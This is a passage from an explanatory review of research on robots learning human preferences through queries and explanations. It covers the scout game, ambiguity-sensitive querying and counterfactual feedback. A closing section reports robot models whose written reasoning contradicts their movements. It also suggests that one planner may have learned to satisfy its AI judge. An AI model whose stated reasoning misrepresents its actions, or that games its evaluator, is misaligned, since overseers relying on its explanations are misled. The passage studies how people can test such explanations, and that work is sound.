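Yuan and colleagues try to get more out of each answer by adding a further update. They reason that a commander who knows the scouts are learning will choose answers that help them learn. The scouts therefore work out where each possible answer would have left their weights, and assume that the commander prefers the answers that leave them closest to the truth:

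P(answer) ∝ exp(−β₂ × ‖weights after that answer − true weights‖²)

The double bars again measure the distance between two lists of numbers, and β₂ sets how reliably the commander picks the most helpful answer. The scouts then take an extra step:

extra change = 2 × β₂ × η² × (g for the answer given − average g over all possible answers)

The quantity g is the change from the previous formula before the program multiplies it by η. The average weights each answer by its probability.

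This calculation needs the true weights, which the scouts don't have, so they use their weights after the ordinary update instead. In the example, these are 0.4 on time and 0.6 on bombs. An acceptance would have led to 0.6 on time and 0.4 on bombs. With β₂ at 5, the model gives the rejection a probability of 0.60 and the acceptance 0.40. For the weight on time, g is −0.5 for the rejection, and its average, weighted by these probabilities, is −0.10. The difference is −0.40, so the extra change is 0.4 × −0.40, or −0.16. The weight on bombs rises by 0.16, and the scout ends up with 0.24 on time and 0.76 on bombs.

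One click has moved the scout's weights almost all the way to the commander's weights of 0.2 and 0.8. But according to the scouts' formula, someone whose true weights were 0.45 and 0.55 would also reject this route slightly more than half the time. After that rejection, the scout would still end up with 0.24 and 0.76, much further from that person's true weights than the ordinary update would have left it. Because the scout measures helpfulness against its own first guess, with a single proposal the extra step can only push the weights further in the direction they have already moved. With three proposals there are eight possible combinations of answers, so the extra step can also change how much each proposal counts.

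Milli and Dragan identified this kind of risk, in which a robot expects teaching from someone who isn't teaching. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan, 2022), a dissertation that retells the study, gives some evidence for the approach from other tasks. When a simulated teacher chose helpful examples, within 2,000 steps learners that expected this had converged, while ordinary learners had learned only a limited amount in most tasks. But every group of scouts in the game used the extra step, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

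The scouts' model also assumes that the commander knows the scouts' current weights. Otherwise, the commander couldn't tell which answer would bring those weights closest to the true ones. The experiment checked whether people knew the scouts' weights, and many didn't.

### Proposing the best plan

The scouts' proposals are queries, but the scouts don't choose them for information gain. They propose whatever they currently think is best.

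Yuan and colleagues give two reasons for having the robots propose their best plan instead of the most informative one. The most informative proposal is usually the one the robots are least sure about, and a commander who keeps seeing such proposals may conclude that the robots are unreliable. A best plan also shows what the scouts believe about the commander's values. If all three scouts ignore the suspicious circuits when the commander cares about bombs, the commander can see the mistake and correct it by rejecting the routes.

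Besides a new rule for choosing proposals, the algorithm would need to track uncertainty about the weights. The scouts keep only a single estimate of them. That is enough for choosing plans, because the score is a weighted sum and depends only on the average weights. But a robot can't calculate information gain without knowing which other weights are still plausible. Without that information, the scouts couldn't have told the commander which goals had uncertain weights.

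The scouts, like the coffee robot that keeps proposing path B, learn little from a best plan when their mistake doesn't affect it. For example, they might undervalue gold on a map with no gold near the best route. Yuan writes in the dissertation that robots need to know when and how to make proposals so that the answers are as informative as possible. The scouts do this only indirectly, by making their mistakes visible.

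No group in the experiment received proposals chosen for information gain, so the claim that such proposals would have put people off is untested here. *Here's What I've Learned* offers some support for it, but its combined score suggests that the scouts didn't have to give up information gain altogether.

### Three groups and three kinds of message

Yuan and colleagues recruited psychology students at two campuses of the University of California, in San Diego and Los Angeles, and gave them course credit. The students played in a web browser because of the pandemic, so no one met a physical robot. Before playing, they had to pass a test on the rules. The researchers gave each person one of the seven missions at random and placed them at random in one of three groups:

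- The proposal-only group saw each route on the map with a plain description of which scout wanted to take it.
- The brief-explanation group also saw one sentence on what the route was good for, such as that it was among the best 1% of the sampled routes for saving time.
- The full-explanation group saw the brief explanation and a longer one. The longer one gave the costs as well, for example that a scout wanted to save time at the expense of exploring and collecting, and described how the scouts' weights were changing.

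The scouts planned and learned in the same way in all three groups.

The explanations also adapted to each person. After every round, commanders rated how satisfied they were with the scouts' explanations, and the program used the ratings to choose the next kind of sentence. It could also shorten messages it had already given. Yuan and colleagues took the idea of shortening messages from research on great apes. After enough repetitions, a chimpanzee that raises its arm before a playful hit may start a game just by raising its arm. The experiment had no group with explanations that didn't adapt, so it can't show whether adapting them helped.

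Every two rounds, commanders used four sliders to estimate the percentages the scouts had settled on. Every five rounds, they rated how confident they were in the scouts and how likely the scouts' actions were to cause harm. The scouts didn't use any of these answers. The sliders may still have affected the commanders, because they repeatedly prompted all of them, including those who received no explanation, to think about what the scouts had learned.

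Of the 167 people who passed the test on the rules, the researchers excluded 19 for failing attention checks during the game and 13 more whose alignment results were unusually high or low at any stage. That left 135 people, 45 in each group. Excluding people because of the result under study is risky, and the 13 were unevenly spread, with seven from the full-explanation group, four from the proposal-only group and two from the brief-explanation group. Thirteen people are probably too few to account for the largest differences in the results, but they could affect the smaller ones.

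### What the scouts learned

To measure how well the scouts had learned, Yuan and colleagues compared two rankings of the four goals: the ranking by the commander's true percentages and the ranking by the scouts' estimate. They used Kendall's tau, which looks at every pair of goals and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

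The four goals form six pairs. If the true order is bombs, exploring, time, gold, and the scouts' order is bombs, time, exploring, gold, then the scouts have five pairs in the right order and one in the wrong order, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. A perfect match gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and random guessing gives 0 on average.

| | Proposal only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
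|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau between the scouts' ranking and the true one | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Equivalent number of pairs in the right order, out of six | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Average number of rounds | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

Guessing would put three of the six pairs in the right order on average, so the scouts that gave no explanation did only slightly better than chance, while the scouts that gave full explanations got halfway from chance to a perfect ranking. The difference between the groups was significant (p < 0.001) at all four points where the researchers tested it, starting a quarter of the way through the game. The brief and full groups didn't differ significantly.

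According to *Aiming to Enhance Human-robot Collaboration with AI*, from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), where some of the researchers work, the robots aligned with the user's values as early as 25% of the way through the game. The paper itself claims that, at that stage, the scouts in all three groups had at least 60% of the ranking right (a tau of 0.2). It's impressive that the scouts made any progress in about four rounds, but "aligned" overstates a 60% score when guessing gets 50%.

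Tau can also understate how well the scouts learned, because some missions contained ties. If one goal dominates and the other three are equal, only three of the six pairs have a correct order. Scouts that identified the dominant goal and ranked the rest arbitrarily would then have a tau of 0.5 by the formula above, or 0.71 by a common version that corrects for ties. An average of 0.5 may therefore reflect better learning than it seems to.

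However, tau doesn't measure how much more one goal matters than another. Scouts that put 28% on bombs and 24% on each of the other goals would get the same tau as scouts that put 70% on bombs and 10% on each of the others. In the coffee example, L (−3 on closeness) and the milder person (−1.1) would have the same ranking, because both care more about the laptop than about time. A robot that only knew the ranking couldn't work out how long a detour either of them would accept.

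The scouts' rankings stopped improving after about a quarter of the game, possibly because the scouts were by then proposing plans that the commander found good enough to accept, which would have left them little to learn from the answers. If so, a few late proposals chosen for information gain might have helped more than further explanation. The weights may also have kept improving without changing the rankings.

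### What people learned about the scouts

The researchers also used Kendall's tau to compare the scouts' weights with the commander's slider settings. People in both groups that received explanations read the scouts' values better at the end of the game than at the beginning (p = 0.002 for brief and 0.007 for full). People in the proposal-only group did not improve significantly (p = 0.776), although they had watched the scouts propose and move for about 15 rounds.

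Full explanations worked best. From the middle of the game onwards, people who received them understood the scouts significantly better than the proposal-only group did (p < 0.001 at each stage). They also did better than the brief-explanation group (p between 0.019 and 0.031), but this smaller advantage is less certain because the researchers compared three groups at several stages and used the ordinary 0.05 threshold for every test. The brief-explanation group did significantly better than the proposal-only group only at the end of the game (p = 0.026).

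Yuan and colleagues conclude that explanations help people understand what the scouts currently believe, so people give better answers and the scouts learn more from them. The results don't fit this account very well. The scouts that gave brief explanations were already ahead of the silent ones a quarter of the way through, long before their commanders could read the scouts' values significantly better. The people in the full-explanation group, who understood the scouts best, didn't teach them significantly better than the brief group did.

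A simpler account is that the brief explanations helped people judge the routes. A line across unexplored tiles doesn't show whether the route is fast or good for finding bombs. Someone told that it is among the fastest can look at the percentages on the screen and decide. If so, explanations improve teaching by making the question easier to answer correctly, and the person doesn't need a theory of what the scouts believe. The researchers could test this by giving one group facts about the route and another only the scouts' current weights. In the experiment they ran, only the full-explanation group heard about changes in the weights, and that group always received the facts about the route as well.

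Yuan and colleagues suggest two reasons why full explanations didn't improve the scouts' learning further. People may have had no attention to spare after following three scouts and a map, or the eight possible answers in each round may have been too simple to convey what they had learned from the explanations. The limit on answers is probably the bigger obstacle. A commander who sees that the scouts are right about bombs but undervalue gold can still only accept or reject each of three routes. People teaching the Fetch arm to sort cups had the same trouble when they could see what it hadn't learned but had no answer that would teach it. If commanders could have replied "Gold matters more than that", the full explanations might have improved the scouts' learning too.

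The scouts assume that the commander knows their current weights, but the slider results showed no sign that people in the proposal-only group learned them. Those scouts still treated answers as lessons tailored to their weights, which the commander couldn't have provided, and this may have made them learn less accurately. Li and colleagues avoid the assumption by having their simulated person estimate the robot's belief from its actions, but they haven't tested whether this would help with real people who get no explanation.

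### Time and trust

Full explanations lengthened the game from 20.8 to 32.3 minutes. Dividing playing time by rounds gives about 81 seconds a round for proposals alone, 82 with brief explanations and 120 with full ones. Brief explanations added almost no time, and the scouts that gave them learned nearly as much as those that gave full ones. Brief explanations are therefore better if the only aim is to teach the robots. Full ones are worth the extra time when the person needs to know what the robots believe, for instance before letting them work unsupervised.

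The three groups didn't differ significantly in how much they trusted the scouts. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people had little reason to distrust any of them, because the scouts always reached the destination and were unlikely to make a disastrous mistake. The result also fits Bhat and colleagues' finding that, when robots started with no information about people's values, people most trusted the robot that adopted those values, which all the scouts were trying to do. People rated their trust only every five rounds, so most gave about three ratings per game, and a small effect could easily have gone undetected.

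Trust and rankings are only indirect signs that the scouts did a better job for the commander. Yuan and colleagues did not test whether better alignment improves task performance, leaving that to future work.

### Assigned values and later work

All the scouts asked for approval in every group, so the experiment compares ways of explaining and provides no evidence on asking versus watching. The researchers also use "passive" in a sense that doesn't require watching anyone, which can be confusing. In the BIGAI article, Yixin Zhu, who helped supervise the project, contrasts the scouts with "passive machine–active user" systems. Those systems can explain their decisions, but what the user understands or thinks of them doesn't affect later decisions.

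Assigning the commanders' values made it possible to check the scouts' estimate, but it also made teaching much easier, because the percentages stayed on the screen throughout the game. A commander only had to compare a route with four numbers, whereas L would have to work out how much a laptop's safety is worth in extra seconds, and might answer differently on different days. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023) contrasts the scout game with its own set-up, in which the person and the robot each have a reward function and neither is the true one. Bhat and colleagues used the same approach and looked at how aligning the two reward functions affected trust and team performance.

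Explanations might have a further effect when a robot is learning a person's own values. If a robot tells L that it is saving time by passing close to the laptop, L may realize for the first time that the laptop matters. The explanation would then help L form the preference that the robot is trying to learn. The scout game couldn't detect this effect because the commander's values were already on the screen as four percentages.

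There seems to be no published replication of the experiment. *Communicative Learning* (Yuan and Zhu, 2023), a journal article with the same title as the dissertation, develops the approach into a general theory of learning in which teacher and student each model the other's mind. The BIGAI article describes plans to try the system on more tasks and on physical robots. Zilong Zheng, one of the lead researchers on the game, has since worked on *In-situ Value-aligned Human-Robot Interactions with Physical Constraints* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2025), which is about robots equipped with large language models.

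The team proposes a framework for robots to weigh a person's preferences against physical constraints, along with a benchmark of everyday household activities. Its robots are meant to learn preferences and apply them to future situations, whereas the scouts began each game with equal weights. Yuan and colleagues suggest that robots could learn about a person over several games with different maps and missions, and replace the general model of how people answer with one fitted to that person.

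## Can a robot explain what it is unsure of and get better teaching?

The scouts couldn't tell the commander which weights they were unsure of. In May 2026, Merker and colleagues published Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), which lets a robot arm tell its teacher what it is unsure of. The robot searches a person's demonstrations for features the person may have taught poorly, names those features aloud, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

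### Indifferent or not paying attention

Suppose L shows the robot ten trips with a cup of coffee, and the cup passes the laptop at a different distance each time. L may not care how close it gets, or may care a lot but have been concentrating on keeping the cup level. Ordinary IRL infers that L doesn't care, because it treats inconsistent behaviour as a sign of a low weight.

Merker and colleagues describe the problem with a small change to the noisily rational formula. Instead of one β for the person as a whole, each feature has its own:

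P(ξ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ · wᵢ · φᵢ(ξ))

Here wᵢ is the person's weight on feature i, and βᵢ measures how carefully they attended to it. The robot can only learn their product. If L isn't thinking about the laptop, the product for closeness is 0 × −3 = 0. N doesn't care about laptops, so the product is 0 however attentive N is. Both take path A, close to the laptop, on 73% of trips, so the robot couldn't tell them apart however many trips it watched.

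Closeness is then an underspecified feature, meaning the demonstrations contain too little information to determine its weight. A feature can also be underspecified when it is physically hard to control.

A robot could still try to infer from behaviour alone what a person was attending to. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated drivers. Each driver considered only some of the objects on the road when planning. This selection depended on how well the resulting plan would work, how many objects the driver had to keep track of, and habits such as ignoring ice. From 125 trips by each of 1,000 drivers, the method recovered the habit of ignoring traffic cones much better than the habit of ignoring parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even drivers inclined to ignore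 parked cars usually attended to them, so the habit had little effect on how they drove.

Their program was also given the number of points each outcome was worth to the drivers. A robot that knew L's weight on closeness could likewise estimate whether L had been attending to the laptop, but the coffee robot knows neither L's weight nor whether L was attending. ASQ therefore uses the demonstrations only to find suspicious features and lets the person decide what those features mean.

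### Finding the suspicious features

People who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady from one demonstration to the next, so ASQ begins by calculating the variance of each feature across the demonstrations. If φⱼ is the feature's total on trip j and there are n trips, then:

variance = Σ (φⱼ − average φ)² / (n − 1)

Some features naturally vary more than others, so a feature's variance has to be compared with a baseline. To build one, the program simulates demonstrators who attend closely to some features (β = 80) and ignore the rest (β = 0), covering every possible combination of features. It records each feature's variance when the simulated person attended to it and when they didn't. These two reference distributions show how likely an observed variance is in either case.

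The program then compares every possible set of neglected features using Bayes' rule. Suppose the coffee robot tracks only the tilt of the cup and its distance from the laptop. In L's ten trips, the tilt hardly varied but the distance varied a lot. The table uses invented likelihoods and assumes the four sets are equally likely at the start.

| What L neglected | Likelihood of the tilt variance | Likelihood of the distance variance | Product | Probability |
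|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Tilt | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Distance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The robot picks the most probable set, which here is the distance alone.

Irrelevant features also vary, because nobody controls details such as how far a coffee cup passes from an apple. GPT-5.2 first filters these features out, as in Merker and colleagues' later method. It is prompted to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to commonly lead to a clearly bad outcome, and to drop it if in doubt. Eight features give 256 possible sets to compare, and removing four irrelevant features leaves 16 sets.

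This filter spares people pointless questions, but it is not well suited to a robot that is supposed to learn what one particular person values. If L worries about spills on an expensive fountain pen on the table, but a typical person wouldn't, the robot would never ask about it.

The variance test also has blind spots. Merker and colleagues mention features that stay constant during the demonstrations as a cause of underspecification, but a constant feature has no variance, so the test treats it as well taught. If L gives all ten demonstrations with the laptop in another room, the test won't flag the laptop feature. It also won't flag a consistent mistake. When L sits low at the table and keeps misjudging path A, the distance hardly varies, so the robot treats L as a careful teacher.

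The calculation also treats the variances as independent, although Merker and colleagues acknowledge that features are often correlated. On a table where L can only take path A or path B, each extra unit of time comes with one less unit of closeness. The two features then have the same variance, so steady behaviour can't show which of them L was controlling.

### One sentence and two ways of reading a demonstration

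Once the robot has its list, it fills in a sentence template to produce, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." It then asks for more demonstrations that take the named feature into account.

ASQ models the original and new demonstrations differently because the person was attending to different things in each set. For the original demonstrations, it gives the named features a low β and the others a high β. For the new ones, it reverses these values. Maximum-entropy IRL then finds the single set of weights that best fits both sets. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low values by testing candidates on simulated people.

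In the coffee example, suppose L gives ten trips while thinking only about time, then five while thinking only about the laptop, and that the high β is 1 and the low β is 0. On average, L takes path B on 2.7 of the first ten trips and 4.8 of the last five. If the robot pools them, it sees path B half the time and concludes that L finds a unit of closeness as bad as a unit of time. If it instead uses the first ten trips only to learn about time and the last five only to learn about closeness, it recovers L's true weights of −1 for time and −3 for closeness.

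That success depends on L behaving as the robot assumes. If L still minds the delay during the last five trips, L takes path B only 88% of the time, and the robot infers a weight of −2 on closeness. If L attends to the laptop twice as carefully as the robot expects, the robot infers −6 and would accept a detour twice as long as L wants. A person who concentrates on one feature isn't trading it off against others, so the robot has to infer how L weighs time against closeness from how consistent L is in each set of trips, using assumed values of β.

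### Testing it on simulated people

Merker and colleagues first tested ASQ in the simulated coffee scene. A simulated person gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the four relevant features, then up to five more on whichever features the robot named. For comparison, other robots asked about random features, chosen either once at the start or again for each demonstration. An "oracle" robot knew which features the person had neglected. The score was again the true reward of the paths each robot ranked highest, scaled to the range of true rewards across all test paths.

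When the simulated person had neglected any one feature, ASQ did better than the random robots and performed nearly as well as the oracle. It also did better than the random robots when the person had neglected two features, though how much better depended on which two. When the person had neglected the height above the table, the robot scored well before it asked anything, because paths that did well on the other three features also tended to stay low. An underspecified feature doesn't always lead to bad behaviour, so some of the robot's questions may fix problems that would never have affected what it did.

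With the scene's four irrelevant objects added to the robot's list of features, ASQ matched or beat the random robots in every case. The random robots now wasted some of their requests on objects the simulated person didn't care about.

These results show that the steps work together when people behave as the formula predicts. The simulated people attended perfectly to whatever the robot named, ignored everything else, and always cared about all four relevant features. So even in simulation, the robot never met someone like N, who neglects a relevant feature because it doesn't matter to them.

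### Twelve people and a real arm

A user study tested whether the sentence helps human teachers. Twelve participants, six women and six men, guided a Franka arm by hand as it carried a mug to the edge of a table. The researchers told them the four objectives at the start and again before each condition: keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from electronics and people. They also said that the robot was "bad at this task" and asked for demonstrations that focused only on what it didn't understand.

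Each person taught the robot in three ways, and the order varied between people:

- In the unguided condition, the robot simply asked them to show it how to move the mug.
- In the rollout condition, the robot first carried out the trip it currently thought best, then asked for a demonstration.
- In the explanation condition, the robot named the feature it was uncertain about, then asked for a demonstration that focused on it.

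After a practice round, participants gave three demonstrations for a robot that hadn't learned about distance to people, and three for one that hadn't learned about distance to the laptop. The program learned a reward function from each person's demonstrations combined with a fixed initial set.

| | Unguided | Rollout | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the robot's score | −0.018 | −0.016 | +0.021 |
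| Workload score | 28.1 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
| Seconds per demonstration | 17.3 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| Participants who preferred it | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The robot's score improved only in the explanation condition, which differed significantly from each of the other conditions (p < 0.001). Without an explanation, the extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse. Seeing the robot's own attempt was no better than seeing nothing (p = 0.966).

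However, the improvement of 0.021 is small, about 2% of the distance between the best and worst paths on the test. It might matter if it determines whether coffee lands on a laptop, but the score alone isn't enough to tell.

Neither workload nor the time people took differed significantly between the conditions. Merker and colleagues point out that participants pushed the same arm through the same motion however much they knew. They suggest that outside the laboratory, explanations might reduce work by lowering the number of demonstrations a robot needs, but in this study everyone gave the same number.

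Participants also had no clear favourite. One preferred the rollout because "seeing the path the robot thought was best" gave them something definite to correct. Another liked the explanation because it spared them from "trying to do several things at once". A third preferred no guidance because knowing what confused the robot meant having to "think a bit more".

### Where the gain came from

The explanation condition in the table differs from the other two in two ways. Only its participants heard which feature to focus on, and only their demonstrations were interpreted with separate values of β. In the other conditions, the robot used the same β for every demonstration. Merker and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a robot can't assume people focused on a feature it hasn't told them to focus on.

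The researchers then separated the two effects. When the robot interpreted the explained demonstrations in the ordinary way, its score changed by −0.017, almost the same as in the other conditions. When they applied the separate values of β to all three conditions, the robot still did somewhat better with explanations, but the differences were no longer significant (all p ≥ 0.183).

The demonstrations people gave after hearing the explanation were not clearly better for teaching the robot. Most of the gain came from how the robot interpreted them. With the separate values, the robot uses the new demonstrations mainly to learn about the named feature, which probably keeps them from disturbing what it had already learned about the others. The explanation justified this interpretation, but in this study the same interpretation also helped without an explanation.

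The explanation could still help. In an ordinary kitchen, L might respond to a request without an explanation by demonstrating how to keep the cup level, and a robot that treated this as a lesson about the laptop would learn something false. In the study, people in the other conditions knew the four objectives and were told to concentrate on the robot's weakness, so their attention may have matched the weighting's assumptions better than L's would. With 12 people, the study could also have missed a modest benefit from better demonstrations.

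Nearly all participants reported emphasizing the feature named in the explanation, whereas after a rollout they often misidentified what the robot had got wrong. But their demonstrations changed less than their reports suggest. In the laptop task, the average score for distance from the laptop (higher means further away) was 0.380 with the explanation, 0.378 without guidance and 0.360 after a rollout.

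The bigger change was in the features that the robot didn't mention. When the robot asked about distance to people, the spread between participants was 3.4 times as large as in the unguided condition for how far they kept from the laptop, and 1.9 times as large for how upright they held the mug. Merker and colleagues interpret this as people relaxing their control over whatever the robot hadn't named. The figures compare the averages of different participants, so they are only indirect evidence that any one person became less careful. If people did become less careful, a robot that pools all its demonstrations could correct its behaviour near the laptop but learn to tilt the cup.

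Participants also differed more on the named feature itself. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to demonstrate a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had before. Others kept the mug as far away as they could. Both responses are sensible, because the explanation named the feature without stating the robot's question about it. The robot could have said "I don't know whether I should take a longer route to avoid the laptop", which would have made clear what kind of answer it needed.

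The study didn't test two parts of ASQ with people. The explanation always named the correct feature, so the results don't show what happens when the variance test is wrong. In that case the robot would use the new demonstrations to learn about a feature that L had already taught well, and give little weight to anything they revealed about the feature L had failed to teach. Participants were also told to care about all four objectives, so the results show how people fill a gap they agree exists, but not whether ASQ can tell inattentive L from indifferent N. In principle it can, because N's new trips would still pass the laptop at all distances, but N might take the robot's question as a hint that the laptop ought to matter and start avoiding it to be helpful.

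### The same sentence with comparisons

In their October follow-up, Merker and colleagues used nearly the same sentence to introduce comparison questions. Twelve people answered questions under four conditions. The robot started from either its ordinary belief or an edited one, with its wrong lessons about neglected features removed, and it either gave an explanation or didn't. Explanations improved learning (p < 0.001) by about as much as the edited belief did. Using both improved learning by more than the sum of the separate gains.

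Here the explanation did reduce workload, which averaged about 17 out of 100 with it and 25 without it. People also found the questions easier to answer and better understood what the robot was trying to learn from each one, but they didn't feel that the questions covered the important parts of the task any better. The lower workload fits the result with the Franka arm. Pushing an arm along a path is equally tiring whatever the person is thinking about, but judging two clips on one feature takes less thought than judging them on four.

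The follow-up doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the person or from the robot's reading of their answers. When the robot gives an explanation, it assumes that the person judged the two paths only by the named feature. It also chooses its questions using this assumption, so the explanation changes what it asks, how people answer and what it concludes. The study had no condition in which people heard the explanation while the robot chose its questions and interpreted the answers in the usual way. Comparing that condition with the full method would show how much the person's attention contributes.

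Simulations for the same paper showed a problem with focusing on one feature for too long. When the simulated person had neglected a single feature, robots that used explanations improved quickly over the first few questions and then got worse. The answers kept increasing the weight on the named feature. Because the weight vector has a maximum length, the other weights had to shrink, and no answer contained information about the balance between them.

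L would cause the same problem by following the instruction faithfully. L prefers path A, which scores −4, to a detour with time 5 and closeness 0, which scores −5. But if the robot has asked L to focus on the laptop, L picks the detour. The robot takes this as further evidence that closeness matters, and never learns that some detours are too long. One participant noticed the difficulty and wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over the others. Another said they "liked balancing" the features themselves. As in the first study, participants had no significant preference for the explanations overall.

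Merker and colleagues propose that the robot should widen its instruction as it learns, though they haven't tested when or by how much. The natural sequence for the coffee robot would be to ask L to focus on the laptop for a few questions, until it knows that L wants to avoid it, and then to ask L to weigh the laptop against the delay.

### Letting people say whether a feature matters

ASQ asks people to demonstrate how to handle a feature without first asking whether they care about it. In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) ask people directly whether a feature matters to them. Their example is a household robot that trained on ceramic and metal mugs and crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. The owner may not realize that the glass caused the crash, since the cause could also have been the table or the mug's position.

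Their method works in three stages:

1. The person demonstrates what the robot should have done. The program then edits the scene, for example by turning the glass mug into a ceramic one, and looks for the smallest edit that would have made the robot behave like the person.
2. The robot shows the person this altered scene, called a counterfactual, and asks whether the difference should matter to the task.
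3. If the person says that it shouldn't, the program makes copies of the demonstration with other materials and the same movements, and trains the robot on them so that it learns to ignore the material.

In a pilot, five people tried to identify the relevant features without help, and none did better than chance. Twenty people then took part in the main experiment, which covered two simulated navigation tasks and a simulated arm moving objects on a table. Each person considered 12 failures. With the counterfactuals, people identified the cause of the failure significantly more often in all three settings (p < 0.001). The gain was largest with the arm, whose scenes could contain 29 shapes and 81 colours.

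The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the counterfactuals a little, because participants judged each failure first from the robot's behaviour alone and then again with the counterfactual, so they had a second attempt as well as more information. The main result still agrees with the Franka study, where people who watched the robot's attempt often misidentified its problem. Watching did help the teachers in Gu and colleagues' grid experiment, but they only had to see where on the map the robot went wrong. A single trip with a coffee cup combines a tilt, a height and several distances, so watching it doesn't show which of them the robot misunderstands.

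Peng and colleagues also tested whether people judged a feature's relevance by the task or just accepted whatever the robot showed them. In some tasks the highlighted feature mattered, as when the goal was to reach the blue object and the counterfactual showed the robot reaching a red one. People correctly rejected the counterfactual in 79% of these cases. In the other 21%, a robot that trusted their answer would have learned to ignore a feature they cared about.

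ASQ leaves out this judgement, which would quickly separate L from N. A coffee robot could show the same trip with and without a laptop on the table and ask whether the laptop should make any difference. L would say yes and N would say no. As with other feature queries, the robot would still need comparisons or demonstrations to find out how much the laptop matters. Merker and colleagues suggest a two-stage version of ASQ in which the robot first asks whether an uncertain feature matters and only then asks for demonstrations of it.

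The counterfactual method is more complex to implement than a one-sentence explanation. The program must have a list of the features that might change and a way to edit each one in a picture of the scene, and it searches through the possible edits by brute force. In the experiment, a program supplied the ideal demonstration that a real owner would have to give. The robot asks only whether a feature matters, so it can learn that colour doesn't matter, but not that blue and green are fine while red isn't. It also can't learn when a feature matters, as in the rule "keep away from the laptop unless the cup has a lid".

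## When do robot explanations mislead, and how can a person check them?

An explanation such as "I'm taking the long way round because it keeps the cup away from your laptop" is reliable when a program builds it from the weights the robot used to choose its path. The scouts' explanations worked roughly like that. Some newer robots instead use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Several of these models write out their reasoning before they move, and a person can read it as an explanation, but the written reasoning isn't guaranteed to determine the movement.

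*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) distinguishes three ways in which a generalist robot can go against people's values. In reasoning misalignment, the plan is bad, as when a robot plans to turn off a building's power outside scheduled maintenance. In action misalignment, the plan is fine but the movement isn't, as when a robot picks up a bag of chips and crushes them. In reasoning-action misalignment, the robot writes a sensible plan and does something else, or does the right thing for the wrong reason. L could catch a bad plan by reading it and a bad movement by seeing the crushed bag. But if the coffee robot avoids a wet patch and says that it is avoiding the laptop, L won't notice the mismatch until the patch dries and the robot stops avoiding that area.

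### Words that don't match the motion

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, measured this mismatch in DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. It writes a passage of reasoning, makes ten steps of movement, and repeats. In about 81% of the passages, the model stated an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper's fingers then moved more than 2 mm in the stated direction in 9.0% of these cases and in the opposite direction in 14.9%. In the other 76.1%, they moved 2 mm or less.

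Many of the cases in which the gripper did not move may not be misleading, since a robot can announce a grasp while its arm is still reaching for the object. The contradictions are harder to explain. When the text announced a release, the gripper closed 23.7% of the time and opened 8.7% of the time.

The researchers then replaced the model's reasoning in 100 test episodes. The arm succeeded in 86% of them with its own reasoning, 89% with correct reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning at all, and none of these differences was significant. The edits still changed the gripper's commands in about 19% to 27% of the edited stretches of movement, so the text affected what the arm did, but not in line with its meaning.

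A robot arm's action can depend on its reasoning text without matching what the text describes, as happened with DeepThinkVLA. This is a problem for one way of scoring explanations. *Fast ECoT* (2025) makes a robot act after only part of its reasoning and measures how far that action differs from the one it takes after the whole passage. A large difference suggests that the action depends on the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the action matches it.

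How closely a robot's actions follow its stated reasoning varies with the task and the model. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, found that DeepThinkVLA's actions follow its reasoning in tasks where language alone determines the goal. Karnik and colleagues also tested a driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, and found that steering it towards correct reasoning cut its collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% on the 300 simulated drives where the car had originally strayed furthest from the correct route. Similar steering raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about its grip from 69% to 90%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

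Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, checked each link in a driving planner's explanations: whether the description fitted the scene, the justification fitted the description, the chosen manoeuvre fitted the justification, and the planned path fitted both the manoeuvre and the justification. They used another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge the links. On about 20,000 unseen German driving scenes, every link held in 27.7% of cases for a planner trained to imitate annotated drives. Further training to reduce errors in the planned path raised this to 43.4%. Adding a reward for consistent explanations raised it to 61.4%, but path errors were about 4% larger than without that reward.

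Some of the last gain may come from learning what Gemini accepts, because the program that supplied the reward was trained on Gemini's judgements. Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The planner with the new reward both recognized the hazard and responded to it for that reason in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They call this a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three.

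Even a perfectly consistent explanation can be false. Foutter and colleagues point out that a model might compute its action without using the text it writes, yet still produce an explanation that matches the action. Reading more explanations won't reveal this. A person has to change the scene or the text and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

L can do this without special equipment. If the coffee robot says it is going the long way because of the laptop, L can take the laptop away. A robot with L's weights would then take the short path, so if this robot still goes the long way, the laptop wasn't its whole reason. A designer can also reduce the mismatch. *Do What You Say* (2025) calls it the "embodied chain-of-thought faithfulness gap", and its method picks, from several possible actions, the one that best follows the written plan. This makes the robot more likely to do what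 it announced, which helps only if the announced plan was good.

### Trust that a true explanation didn't earn

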